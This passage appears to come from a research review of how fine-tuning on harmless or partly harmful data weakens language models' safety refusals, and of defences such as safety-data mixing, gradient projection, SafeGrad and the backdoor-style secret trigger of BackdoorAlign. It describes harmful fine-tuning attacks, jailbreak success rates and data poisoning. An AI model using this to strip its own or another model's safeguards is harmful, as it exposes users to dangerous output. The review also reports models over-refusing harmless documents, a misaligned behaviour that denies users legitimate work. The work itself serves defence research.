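Adding safety examples to the task data reduces the weakening, up to a point. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 21.8%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports steadier gains for Llama-2 trained on medical questions. Its harmfulness score on one test fell from 26.0 with 100 safety examples to 12.2 with 2,500, while task performance rose slightly.

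However, a lack of safety examples does not by itself erode safety much. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. Neither its own answers nor the original datasets were meant to teach refusals, but the model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the human-written ones. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, it was slightly safer than before training.

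This result suggests that erosion depends on how far the training text departs from what the model would have written. It also fits the other two explanations. The model's own answers open in its usual way, and they should produce smaller gradients because the model already assigns them high probability. The insurer might therefore lose less safety if the model drafted the summaries and staff corrected them, although Fraser and colleagues did not test edited answers. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical analysis, also relates the loss of safety to how similar the safety data and task data are.

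### Does safety have its own directions?

Several research groups have built defences on the idea that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space that other abilities hardly use. Others doubt that such directions exist.

Part of the evidence for safety directions comes from gradients. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that, in Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. They could also recover the main safety directions from a single example. But refusals resemble one another much more than solutions to mathematics problems do. A harmless task whose answers were all nearly identical might produce an equally concentrated gradient, so a fairer comparison would include such a task.

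Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, instead use the model's activations on harmful prompts to split each weight matrix into a part that strongly affects the response to those prompts and a part that hardly does. They freeze the first part, build the task adapter from the second, and restrict the adapter so that it has almost no effect on the recorded activations. After training on mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0% with this method, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with *AsFT* (2025), which discourages updates that leave a narrow region around the direction of safety training. However, the restriction covers only activations like those recorded, and a request in cipher may produce quite different ones.

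Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the underlying assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. If that subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should interact with it differently from harmless training. They repeated the tests with models they had trained only on safe answers.

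In one test, models were fine-tuned on either mathematics or harmful answers, and only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace was kept. This preserved more of both the mathematics gain and the harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The directions in the candidate subspace therefore seem to strongly affect behaviour in general.

They next trained a model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the weight change inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but mathematics accuracy also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. Filtering out the supposed safety directions therefore gave no special protection.

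Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (identical subspaces). Two random sets of 40 directions in a space of 4,096 would score about 0.01. All the updates overlapped more than chance, but harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training and less with the original safety training. In the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics training.

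Their last test found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with largely the same main directions. This seems to contradict a result in *Learning to Stay Safe*, where Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to recognise harmful prompts from activations. The classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. Both results can be true because two groups of activations may vary in mostly the same ways but differ consistently along one minor direction. That difference is enough for a classifier to tell them apart, but it barely affects a measure of overall overlap.

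The disagreement about weights may also be smaller than it looks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues recompute the safety gradient at every step, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues look for a fixed subspace and filter the whole update after training. Whenever the safety error has a nonzero gradient, some direction increases it. Avoiding that direction at each step can work even if no fixed subspace is specific to safe behaviour.

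Methods that use a fixed subspace give mixed results. SafeLoRA projects parts of a trained adapter onto directions estimated from the weight difference between the aligned model and its base version. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that, with 5% unsafe data, SafeLoRA reduced Gemma-3-4B's ASR from 48.85% to 4.04% but did not reduce Llama-3.2-3B's, which was 62.12% with SafeLoRA and 60.58% without it. Their own method, which weakens the parts outside the estimated subspace instead of removing them, lowered the ASR to below 2% on both models. They tested the models on plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and detected refusals by matching common phrases.

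If safety has separable directions, the insurer could train a defensive adapter once, keep task updates away from it and expect it to go on working. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that safety has no such directions, the insurer can still add or subtract the adapter's weights, but the adapter's effect will depend on the rest of the model. The insurer would have to retest the defence with each task adapter, and a filter that protects the refusals may also remove some of what the model learned from the letters. A gate that recognises harmful prompts could still work in principle, because it relies on differences in activations rather than a separate region of weights.

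### Training a model that someone has already hardened

The insurer wants to know whether a defence added against jailbreaks survives harmless training, which is a more specific concern than whether an ordinary chat model loses its refusals. Besides defensive LoRAs, such defences include circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and continuous adversarial training. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it begins to produce harmful content. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its activations. Continuous adversarial training is much the same, except that the trainer disturbs the numerical form of the input.

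To measure how much fine-tuning weakens a defence, researchers would attack a hardened model, fine-tune it on a harmless task and then search for new attacks against it. They would do the same with an unhardened copy. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 40% of the time on the unhardened model and 5% on the hardened one, and fine-tuning raises these rates to 55% and 25%. The hardened model's attack success rate has risen by 20 points, but it is still 30 points lower than the unhardened model's. Without the unhardened copy for comparison, researchers could wrongly conclude that the defence had stopped working.

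Direct evidence of this kind is hard to find, though someone may have run the experiment. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safety survives changes to a model, has several of the necessary parts. Its attacks include full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless data, and it re-implements seven defences that developers apply before fine-tuning. One of these, Booster, is designed to resist harmful training data, so its survival would not show that a jailbreak defence survives.

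Other experiments come close, but they mostly measured safety after training that included harmful data. Goel and colleagues tested Vaccine, which prepares a model in advance for later fine-tuning. After 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 86% with Vaccine and 97% without it. An added defence can evidently lose most of its effect under such training. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module during task training. With 5% unsafe data, it reduced Llama's ASR from about 61% to 41%, but Gemma's was about 55% with the module and 49% without it. Those tests also used plain requests. Ponkshe and colleagues did train models on safe answers and then on mathematics, but their main results report accuracy after the mathematics training and harmfulness only after training that included harmful data.

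Results on ordinary chat models don't show how much task fine-tuning weakens an added defence, which may erode more or less than the model's original refusals. Circuit breakers act on the content of an answer as the model writes it, so a change in the opening words might do them little harm. But a defence learned from a few thousand examples may be easier to displace than refusals learned during the developer's much longer training. Testing these guesses would require attacking a hardened model before and after ordinary task training.

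### What makes erosion larger or smaller

The learning rate has the clearest effect of any setting. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage when they trained Llama-2 on Alpaca. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, although it used harmless examples chosen for being unusual.

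There is a mathematical reason for this. Even if a task update avoids the safety gradient completely, it can still increase the safety error because the error surface is curved. Zhang, Ma and colleagues show that the increase in one step is at most

½Lη²‖g‖²

where L limits the curvature and g is the update after they remove the conflicting part. For the same g, doubling the learning rate makes this upper limit four times as high. The learning rate also affects attempts to prevent erosion: in *AsFT*, two methods that add safety examples to the task data worked well only within a narrow range of rates.

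At a low learning rate, the model may simply have learned less of the task. The insurer should therefore compare settings that produce equally good summaries. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues for measuring task performance alongside safety, which many fine-tuning studies don't do.

The effect of more training steps is less consistent. The ASR kept rising for 20 epochs in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' experiments, and Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or stay at its higher level over five. Qi and colleagues found no steady increase with more epochs on Alpaca. They suggest that an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers, in which case a lower score would not mean that its refusals had recovered. More data doesn't always do more harm either. With the unusual examples, harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 samples and then declined,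 perhaps because the larger sets contained more ordinary material.

The effect of adapter rank is largely unknown, since isolating it would take runs that change only the rank. A low rank does not limit the size of a change, and one badly chosen direction may be enough to weaken refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's bound on what LoRA training can erase offers little protection to abilities that use few directions. If refusals depend on only a few directions, as the concentrated safety gradients suggest, LoRA may protect reasoning from safety training much better than it protects safety from task training. This inference extends a simplified linear model well beyond what Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested.

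A model that starts out safer tends to end up safer, but it doesn't necessarily lose less safety during fine-tuning. After 20 epochs of mathematics, ASR had risen by 13.0 points for Llama, 18.4 for Mistral and 19.5 for Qwen. After 20 epochs of code, Llama still had the lowest ASR, but it had the largest rise, at 43.5 points compared with 38.8 for Mistral and 40.7 for Qwen. A defensive adapter that lowers the ASR before task training might likewise leave the insurer with a safer model afterwards without reducing how much safety it loses.

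## Does general safety data cover the requests a task brings?

Even if training on letters did not weaken the insurer's defence, the defence might not cover the requests a summariser receives. General safety data consists mostly of short questions, and a model that has learned to refuse those may still summarise a pasted burglary manual.

In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B a step-by-step plan for a break-in and asked for a three-sentence summary, which the model wrote. After they trained it to refuse harmful documents, it declined to summarize the plan.

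How much harm an answer does depends on the task. Someone who pastes in a manual already has its contents, so a summary adds little. A translation may give them instructions they couldn't read before, and working malware gives them something new. Two tasks with the same attack success rate therefore may not be equally dangerous.

### Harmful requests in four formats

*Multitask-Bench* (Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), tested whether refusals carry over from one type of request to another. Its test set has 205 harmful prompts: 50 ask for a piece of text, 51 for code, 49 for a translation and 55 for a classification, usually a choice between given options. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered or refused.

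Before any fine-tuning, all three main models refused every request for harmful text, but they answered some of the translation and classification requests. GPT-4o-mini answered 91.8% of the translation requests and 51.8% of the classification requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.4% and 80.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 14.3% and 23.2%.

Translation and classification appear to account for 73–92% of the harmful prompts that each model answered. The paper's abstract gives this range, which is easy to misread as the rate at which models answered such prompts, but the detailed results fit a share of all answered prompts. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered about 80 prompts, and about 74 of them were translations or classifications. The two tasks make up 104 of the 205 prompts, so they would account for about half of the answered prompts if the model refused equally well in every format.

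Many of these answers did little harm. The judge counted any answer as a success for the attacker. The translation prompts include abusive tweets, which a content moderator might need to translate. In one classification prompt, the model had to choose whether men or women are "too sensitive", and its answer was biased but hardly dangerous. An angry customer's letter may also contain slurs, and the insurer's staff would still need a summary, but a model that refused to write one would score better on this test.

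Jan and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of one task: summarising scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English or labelling the sentiment of financial news. They conclude that code and translation training weakened safety most, and the evidence for code is strong. After code training, Llama answered 90.2% of harmful code requests (up from 39.2%), 100% of translation requests and 90.9% of classification requests.

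Translation training had less consistent effects. Llama then answered 98% of harmful translation requests but fewer harmful code requests than before. Gemini answered fewer of both.

After code training, Llama still answered only 4% of the requests for harmful text. A firm that tested only those requests would have seen almost no loss of safety. Some of the weakness found after training may have existed before it, so a firm should also test the original model on harmful requests that take the form of the task.

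### Adding safety examples in the task's format

To repair the models, Jan and colleagues added safety examples equal to 20% of the task data. They compared a general set of harmful text requests and safe answers with their own multitask set, which covers all four formats. The table shows Llama's ASR with no safety data, with the general data and with the multitask data.

| Task training | Harmful code requests (%) | Harmful translation requests (%) | Harmful classification requests (%) |
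|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 33.3 → 0 → 0 | 43.1 → 2 → 0 | 69.1 → 9.1 → 2 |
| Code | 90.2 → 60 → 14 | 100 → 74 → 0 | 90.9 → 67.3 → 18 |
| Translation | 25.5 → 2 → 0 | 98 → 98 → 35 | 91 → 52.7 → 0 |
| Classification | 37.3 → 10 → 0 | 68.6 → 36 → 0 | 87.3 → 41.8 → 16.4 |

After translation training, the general safety data did not change the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful translation requests, while the multitask data cut it from 98% to 35%. After summarisation training, the general data already worked well. This result is only partly reassuring for the insurer, because none of the four test formats asks the model to summarise a harmful document.

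The improvement may also be partly due to similar content in the multitask training data and the test set. Both include abusive text to translate, so the model may have learned to refuse insults rather than to recognise dangerous instructions in a translation task. Each format has only about 50 test prompts, so one answer changes the rate by about two points.

A separate screening model did not reliably block harmful task requests either. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful inputs and outputs, cut the original Llama's ASR on code from 39.2% to 5.9%, but only from 29.4% to 23.5% on translation and from 80.4% to 65.5% on classification.

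The multitask data had little effect on how many harmless requests Llama and GPT-4o-mini answered, but adding the safety data to summarisation or translation training lowered the share Gemini answered from about 95% to about 83%. These harmless requests came from the same sources as the task data, such as scientific papers and ordinary French sentences, so the results don't show whether the insurer's model would refuse a letter about a stabbing.

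### Training a model to refuse harmful documents

Fu and colleagues tested the insurer's case more directly. They collected 2,000 harmful documents, about 700 tokens long on average, and paired them with ordinary task instructions and refusals. They then used LoRA to train Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B on these examples together with 20,000 harmless instructions, a form of joint fine-tuning. For a single task, training maximises

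Σ log p(y⁺ | x⁺) + Σ log p(y⁻ | a, x⁻)

The first sum rewards the model for giving the right answer y⁺ to a harmless request x⁺. The second rewards it for giving the refusal y⁻ when the instruction a, such as "summarise this article", comes with a harmful document x⁻. The mixed-task version divides the refusals among several instructions, so the second sum runs over a₁, a₂ and so on. The five tasks were summarisation, translation, sentiment analysis, correcting capitalisation, and next sentence prediction.

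Fu and colleagues trained the models on refusals for one task and tested them on the other four to see whether the defence carried over. Refusals for summarisation transferred best, at least when each model was trained on its best number of examples. Llama-1 still processed 22.0% of harmful documents on the other tasks after training on 2,000 of these refusals, and Llama-2 processed 38.0% after 500. When the refusals came from any other task, the lowest rate was 32.3% for Llama-1 and 51.0% for Llama-2.

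With 500 examples, however, summarisation transferred worst of the five on Llama-1, at 57.5%. The averages also cover different tasks, because each leaves out the task used for training. It would be risky to conclude that summarisation examples are the best choice in general. Even the best result on Llama-2 left more than a third of the harmful documents unblocked.

Training on refusals from several tasks improved coverage more than adding refusals from a single task. Llama-2 processed 75% of harmful documents in the case-correction task after training on 500 refusals for that task alone, but only 30% after training on 500 refusals drawn from all five tasks. With 2,000 refusals for case correction alone, it processed 85%.

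Training on refusals reduced Llama-1's usefulness far more than Llama-2's. Fu and colleagues asked both models to summarise 100 harmless news articles. After single-task training with 1,000 refusals, Llama-1 processed only 22% of the articles, and after mixed training only 9%. Llama-2 processed 98% and 97% respectively. News articles are a reasonable stand-in for customers' letters, since both can describe crimes and accidents without containing requests for help with them. The insurer's newer model may behave more like Llama-2, but Llama-1's results show why the insurer needs to include harmless letters in the test.

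### When safety data resembles the task data

So far, safety examples that resemble the task look like an improvement. However, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a defence may weaken faster if its training data resembles the data for a later task.

They began with Llama-2 models that had no safety training and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The safety data was a set of 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. To choose subsets of it, they compared every safety example with every example of the later task:

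1. They ran each prompt and its answer through a chat model without safety training and recorded the activations at the last token of the answer.
2. They computed the cosine similarity between each safety example's activations and those of each task example. A cosine near 1 means that the two point in nearly the same direction.
3. They averaged these similarities for each safety example and ranked the examples by the result.
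4. They took the top 1,000 or 5,000 as the high-similarity set, the bottom 1,000 or 5,000 as the low-similarity set and an equal number at random for comparison.

After safety training, the models were fine-tuned on either Alpaca's general instructions or SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully.

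| Safety data | Before task training (%) | After Alpaca (%) | After SAMSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33 | 55.33 | 55.67 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.00 | 44.67 | 39.00 |
| 5,000 at random | 6.67 | 41.33 | 36.67 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.67 | 39.67 | 35.67 |
| All 7,774 | 3.33 | 32.33 | 29.67 |

The gap between the most and least similar data is five points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and just over three after SAMSum. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, where a rate near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so neither gap is strong evidence on its own. The direction is more convincing, because in a later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which covers five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the low-similarity data gave the safer model in all eighteen comparisons on harmless tasks without a further defence. The random set did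 not always fall between the other two.

Hsiung and colleagues report a difference of up to 10.33 points. Llama-2-13B shows a gap of that size after training on SAMSum, with scores of 80.33% and 70.00%. But the high-similarity models were already less safe before task training, at 16.67% compared with 10.33% on average, so part of the gap may not be due to their safety eroding faster.

The experiment may also understate the effect. The two sets of 5,000 examples come from a pool of only 7,774, so they must share 2,226, or 45% of each set. Sets of 1,000 don't overlap, and with those, Llama-2-7B's gap after SAMSum was larger, at just over seven points.

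The effect is no reason to discard similar examples, whatever its true size. The full dataset, which contains all of them, gave a safer model than the 5,000 least similar examples in eight of ten comparisons on harmless tasks.

Similarity among the task examples matters too. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca's examples by their activations and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from one group, all requests for lists. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.33%. Training on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data raised it only to 40.67%. A model trained on thousands of near-identical tasks might therefore lose more safety than one trained on varied data, although training on 100 examples for five epochs is very different from the insurer's situation.

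### Do the findings conflict?

The experiments used safety data at different times and tested different requests, which may be why their advice seems contradictory. Safety examples should look like letters if the model is to recognise harmful letters, but unlike letters if the defence is to keep working after the model is trained on letters.

Jan et al. and Fu et al. trained on safety and task examples in the same run, so the safety examples could correct any weakening of refusals caused by the task examples. A close resemblance between the two may have helped, because both would affect the model's response to similar inputs. Hsiung et al. finished the safety training before starting on the task data. In the runs shown above, nothing in the task data reinforced refusals, so a close resemblance could have led task training to change the defence more. Hsiung et al. suggest that a defence learned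 from a narrow range of examples is easier to overwrite, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

Their test also used plain harmful requests, so it could not have shown whether the high-similarity data made a model better at refusing to summarise harmful conversations.

Every safety example was a harmful prompt with a safe answer. Those in the high-similarity sets produced activations closer to those of the task, but they weren't in the form of the task either. Because Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity at the end of the answer, a refusal to summarise a letter might count as unlike an ordinary summary. The insurer therefore can't assume that safety examples built around summarising letters would behave like the high-similarity set.

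The insurer might gain coverage but lose durability if it trained its defensive adapter on harmful letters and then trained the model on ordinary letters with no safety examples. The published figures suggest that coverage matters more. Using multitask rather than general safety data lowered Llama's ASR on translation requests by 63 points after translation training and by 74 after code training, whereas the similarity gaps on Llama-2-7B were mostly below ten points. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models and tests.

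Keeping some safety examples in the task data would reduce the conflict. When Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 3% of SAMSum, the rate of harmful answers fell to 4.33% for the model with high-similarity safety training and 2.00% for the one with low-similarity training. The insurer could also recalibrate the defence afterwards with a few harmful letters. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the format of the safety examples and when the model sees them, then test it on both short questions and harmful documents.

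### Making safety data out of ordinary text

Safety examples for a specialised task can be hard to find. In *Data to Defense*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) try to make them from ordinary questions and answers. They collect more than 500 safety-related phrases from research papers and use GPT-4o to work these into existing text. They discard any version whose helpfulness score drops by more than 10%, then keep the three with the highest perplexity and rewrite those again. They repeat this for five rounds by default.

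Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Liu and colleagues prefer high-perplexity text because they think surprising text contains something new for the model to learn.

Liu and colleagues study harmful examples in fine-tuning data, not disguised prompts. They replaced "jailbreaking attacks" in the paper's original title with "safety compromise" in the 2025 version. In their main experiment, 10% of the training examples were harmful. After fine-tuning on this data without a defence, Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to only 15.2% of harmful requests.

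Including rewritten text in the same training run raised this to 83.6%, but ordinary safety data raised it almost as much, to 82.7%. On Mistral-7B, rewritten text did worse than ordinary safety data, at 72.2% compared with 84.5%. The paper's best results, such as 99.2% on Llama, come from training on rewritten text before, during and after the harmful training. The paper didn't test ordinary safety data with the same three rounds, so the comparison doesn't show that rewriting is the better method.

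The insurer could rewrite some of its own summaries in this way and keep the subject matter of its letters. But the rewritten summaries would still contain no harmful letters and no refusals, so the model might learn a cautious tone without learning which letters to refuse. That tone could also be wrong for a claims summary. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the rewritten answer opens by calling itself "helpful, responsible, and respectful". They tested only general text and left specialised fields to future work.

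### Gaps within a single topic

Safety data that matches the task's format may still not cover the different ways a request can present its subject. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse known jailbreaks on a broad range of harmful subjects, then tested it on one forbidden topic. The model resisted attacks similar to those in its training data, but some requests that framed the topic differently still worked.

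The insurer's safety data could have the same weakness if the harmful instructions were all pasted into one letter template, because the model might learn to recognise the template rather than the instructions. It would be better to vary the type and length of the document and the position of the harmful passage, and to keep some of these variations out of the training data for testing.

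## What happens when safety and task examples are trained together?

The insurer can include safety examples in its task training, so that the run that teaches the model to summarise letters also corrects any weakening of its refusals. Joint fine-tuning of this kind minimises one combined error:

L = L_task + λL_safe

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the reference summaries, and L_safe measures how badly it predicts safe answers to harmful requests. The weight λ, written as μ earlier, balances the two.

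### One adapter or two

The insurer could apply this formula to a single new adapter trained on both kinds of data. It could also keep training a general defensive adapter on letters and safety examples together, so that λ only has to preserve a defence that already works. Or it could update a defensive adapter and a task adapter together.

Updating two adapters does not by itself keep safety and task skill apart. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add BₛAₛ + BₜAₜ to it. Placing Bₛ next to Bₜ and Aₛ on top of Aₜ gives two larger matrices whose product is this sum, so the pair is equivalent to one adapter whose rank is the sum of the two ranks. If both adapters learn from the combined error, nothing makes one learn safety and the other learn summarising. To separate them, the developer would have to train each adapter on its own error or freeze one of them.

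Most of the evidence comes from training either a single new adapter or the model's own weights. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) train one rank-8 LoRA on both kinds of data, and Goel and colleagues also use LoRA for their main results. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) mostly update all the weights but repeat one experiment with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the conflict between task and safety gradients, describe their method as an update to the model's parameters in general.

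All of these experiments start from an ordinary chat model without a separately trained defensive adapter. The run in which Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples to SAMSum is closer to the insurer's case, because their model had already had its own safety training. But that run doesn't compare training a defence further with freezing it, so it doesn't show which the insurer should do with an adapter it already owns.

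### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. At some step the gradient of the task error is (3, 1) and the gradient of the safety error is (−1, 2). Their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the two goals conflict. A small step of size η against the task gradient lowers the task error by about 10η and raises the safety error by about η.

Adding λ times the safety gradient changes the direction of the step to

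(3 − λ, 1 + 2λ)

and the safety error now changes by about −η(5λ − 1). It still rises if λ is below 0.2. At λ = 0.2 the combined gradient is (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient, and the safety error stays where it is. The task error falls by 9.8η instead of 10η, so at this step the protection costs only 2% of the progress on the task. With a larger λ both errors fall, until λ reaches 10. Beyond that point the step makes the summaries worse.

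A developer could get the same result by projection, which removes the part of the task gradient that points against safety:

(3, 1) − (−1/5)(−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4)

Projection is therefore a way of choosing λ at each step. It uses the smallest weight that prevents damage, −(gₜ · gₛ)/‖gₛ‖², where gₜ is the task gradient and gₛ is the safety gradient. Ordinary joint training keeps λ fixed.

The calculation holds only to first order, since a larger step can still raise the safety error if the error surface is curved. It also holds only for the safety examples used to compute gₛ, so a step that doesn't change how the model refuses ten burglary questions may still weaken its refusal of a request in cipher. The calculation also assumes that the weights move exactly along the gradient, but SafeGrad and Zhang and colleagues' method both use AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales the step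 for each weight separately. The actual step therefore need not be perpendicular to the safety gradient.

### Mixing safety examples into the data

In an early defence, Bianchi and colleagues mixed a small number of safety examples into the task data. The mixing ratio then sets λ. If a fraction q of the examples are safety examples and all examples count equally, the average error is (1 − q)L_task + qL_safe, which is, up to a constant factor, the joint objective with λ = q/(1 − q). Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 letters gives λ = 0.1. If the training software averages over tokens instead, long refusals count for more than short summaries, and the effective λ is higher than q/(1 − q).

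Yi and colleagues tested this ratio by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples plus 100 safety examples. Most of the 1,000 were sentences to label as positive or negative, and the rest were harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the model 1,000 plain harmful requests and had Llama Guard judge the answers. The safety examples cut the attack success rate from 34.9% to 3.1% when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 53.8% to 37.5% when 25% was. A ratio that works well for one dataset may therefore be far too low for one with more harmful data, and the problem can't be detected from task accuracy, which stayed at about 94% throughout.

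With harmless task data, the benefit of mixing in safety examples fades as training goes on. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics for five epochs, safety examples lowered the ASR from 7.6% to 4.5%. After 20 epochs, the ASR was 14.5% without them and 13.5% with them. The model may have memorised the safety examples. Once it predicts those refusals almost perfectly, L_safe and its gradient are close to zero, so the safety loss barely opposes the task gradient while other refusals weaken. Fresh safety examples might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

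### A secret prompt for the safety examples

Wang and colleagues designed BackdoorAlign to get more protection from very few safety examples. It borrows from backdoor attacks, in which a few poisoned training examples teach a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input, but it uses the trigger to produce refusals. The company that runs the model generates the trigger, a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, and puts it before the system prompt in every safety example but not in the task examples. After training, the company adds the same prompt to every request.

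Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each of summarising dialogues and turning questions into SQL database queries. Some runs also included 100 harmful examples. The task score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the output and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Summary score | ASR (%) | SQL score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.26 | 3.27 | 0.16 | 3.27 |
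| Task | 0.48 | 6.55 | 0.95 | 8.73 |
| Task + BackdoorAlign | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Task + harmful | 0.48 | 72.00 | 0.95 | 55.64 |
| Task + harmful + plain safety examples | 0.47 | 22.55 | 0.92 | 14.55 |
| Task + harmful + BackdoorAlign | 0.46 | 10.55 | 0.91 | 6.91 |

The runs without harmful data are closest to the insurer's situation. Training on the dialogues doubled the ASR. Adding 55 safety examples with the secret prompt brought it below its original level but lowered the summary score by 0.03. On the test's 275 plain harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 18 (6.55%) to 2 (0.73%). Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. They didn't test plain safety examples in the harmless runs, so we can't tell whether the secret prompt was needed there. When the training data included harmful examples, using the secret prompt roughly halved the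 ASR compared with mixing in plain safety examples. In a LoRA run on 100 harmful examples and no task data, the ASR was 40.36% with 11 plain safety examples and 2.91% with BackdoorAlign.

Much of the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the secret prompt. In another experiment on purely harmful data, the attack success rate was 3.64% with the prompt and 26.18% without it. The insurer runs its own model and can add the prompt's 150 tokens to each letter with little extra compute, but it couldn't safely give the weights to a partner who doesn't know about the prompt.

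The model may also learn to refuse whenever the secret prompt appears, because in training the prompt comes only before harmful requests. The task scores show that this did not happen with ordinary dialogues and database questions. But neither those scores nor the study's other tests of usefulness, which used exam questions and general conversation, show whether the model would refuse when given a letter about a stabbing.

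### Alternating and projecting

Lisa (Huang et al., 2024) alternates between some training steps on safety examples and some on the task. The share of steps spent on safety acts much like λ. The model could stop refusing harmful requests during a long stretch of task training, so Lisa also penalises moving the weights far from where they were at the last switch.

SafeGrad computes the task and safety gradients at every step. If their dot product is negative, it projects the task gradient as in the worked example. It then adds the safety gradient with a fixed weight ρ, normally 1. In the example, this gives (2.8, 1.4) + (−1, 2) = (1.8, 3.4), the same as a plain weighted sum with λ = 1.2. SafeGrad is thus equivalent to a weighted sum in which λ equals ρ by default and is higher whenever the gradients conflict.

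SafeGrad also replaces the usual safety error. Ordinary refusal training rewards the model only for the exact words of the reference answer. SafeGrad instead compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p₀(x) log(p₀(x)/p(x))

Here p₀(x) is the original model's probability for token x and p(x) is the current model's. D is zero when the two are equal for every token. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the original model gives a probability of 70% to "I", 29% to "Sorry" and almost none to "Sure". If the reference refusal opens with "I", ordinary training raises only that word's probability, while the KL term also keeps "Sorry" likely and "Sure" unlikely, so each safety example carries more information. With ten safety examples, the ASR was 4.6% with the KL term and 31.5% with the ordinary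 error.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B, averaged over runs in which 5% to 25% of the task data was harmful. Each cell gives the ASR and then the task accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | No defence | Plain mixing | Lisa | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 49.4 / 94.3 | 22.8 / 94.2 | 32.8 / 94.1 | 4.0 / 93.7 |
| News topics | 42.0 / 86.7 | 20.0 / 86.7 | 22.6 / 86.2 | 3.9 / 85.9 |
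| Mathematics | 33.2 / 60.0 | 20.9 / 56.2 | 8.2 / 61.8 | 3.8 / 66.2 |

Lisa did worse than plain mixing on sentiment and news but much better on mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on harmless data, Lisa consistently did better than plain mixing. For example, after 20 epochs of training on code, Llama's ASR was 32.4% with Lisa and 38.5% with plain mixing. Both sets of figures come from researchers who were comparing Lisa with their own method, and they may not have tuned its extra settings for each task.

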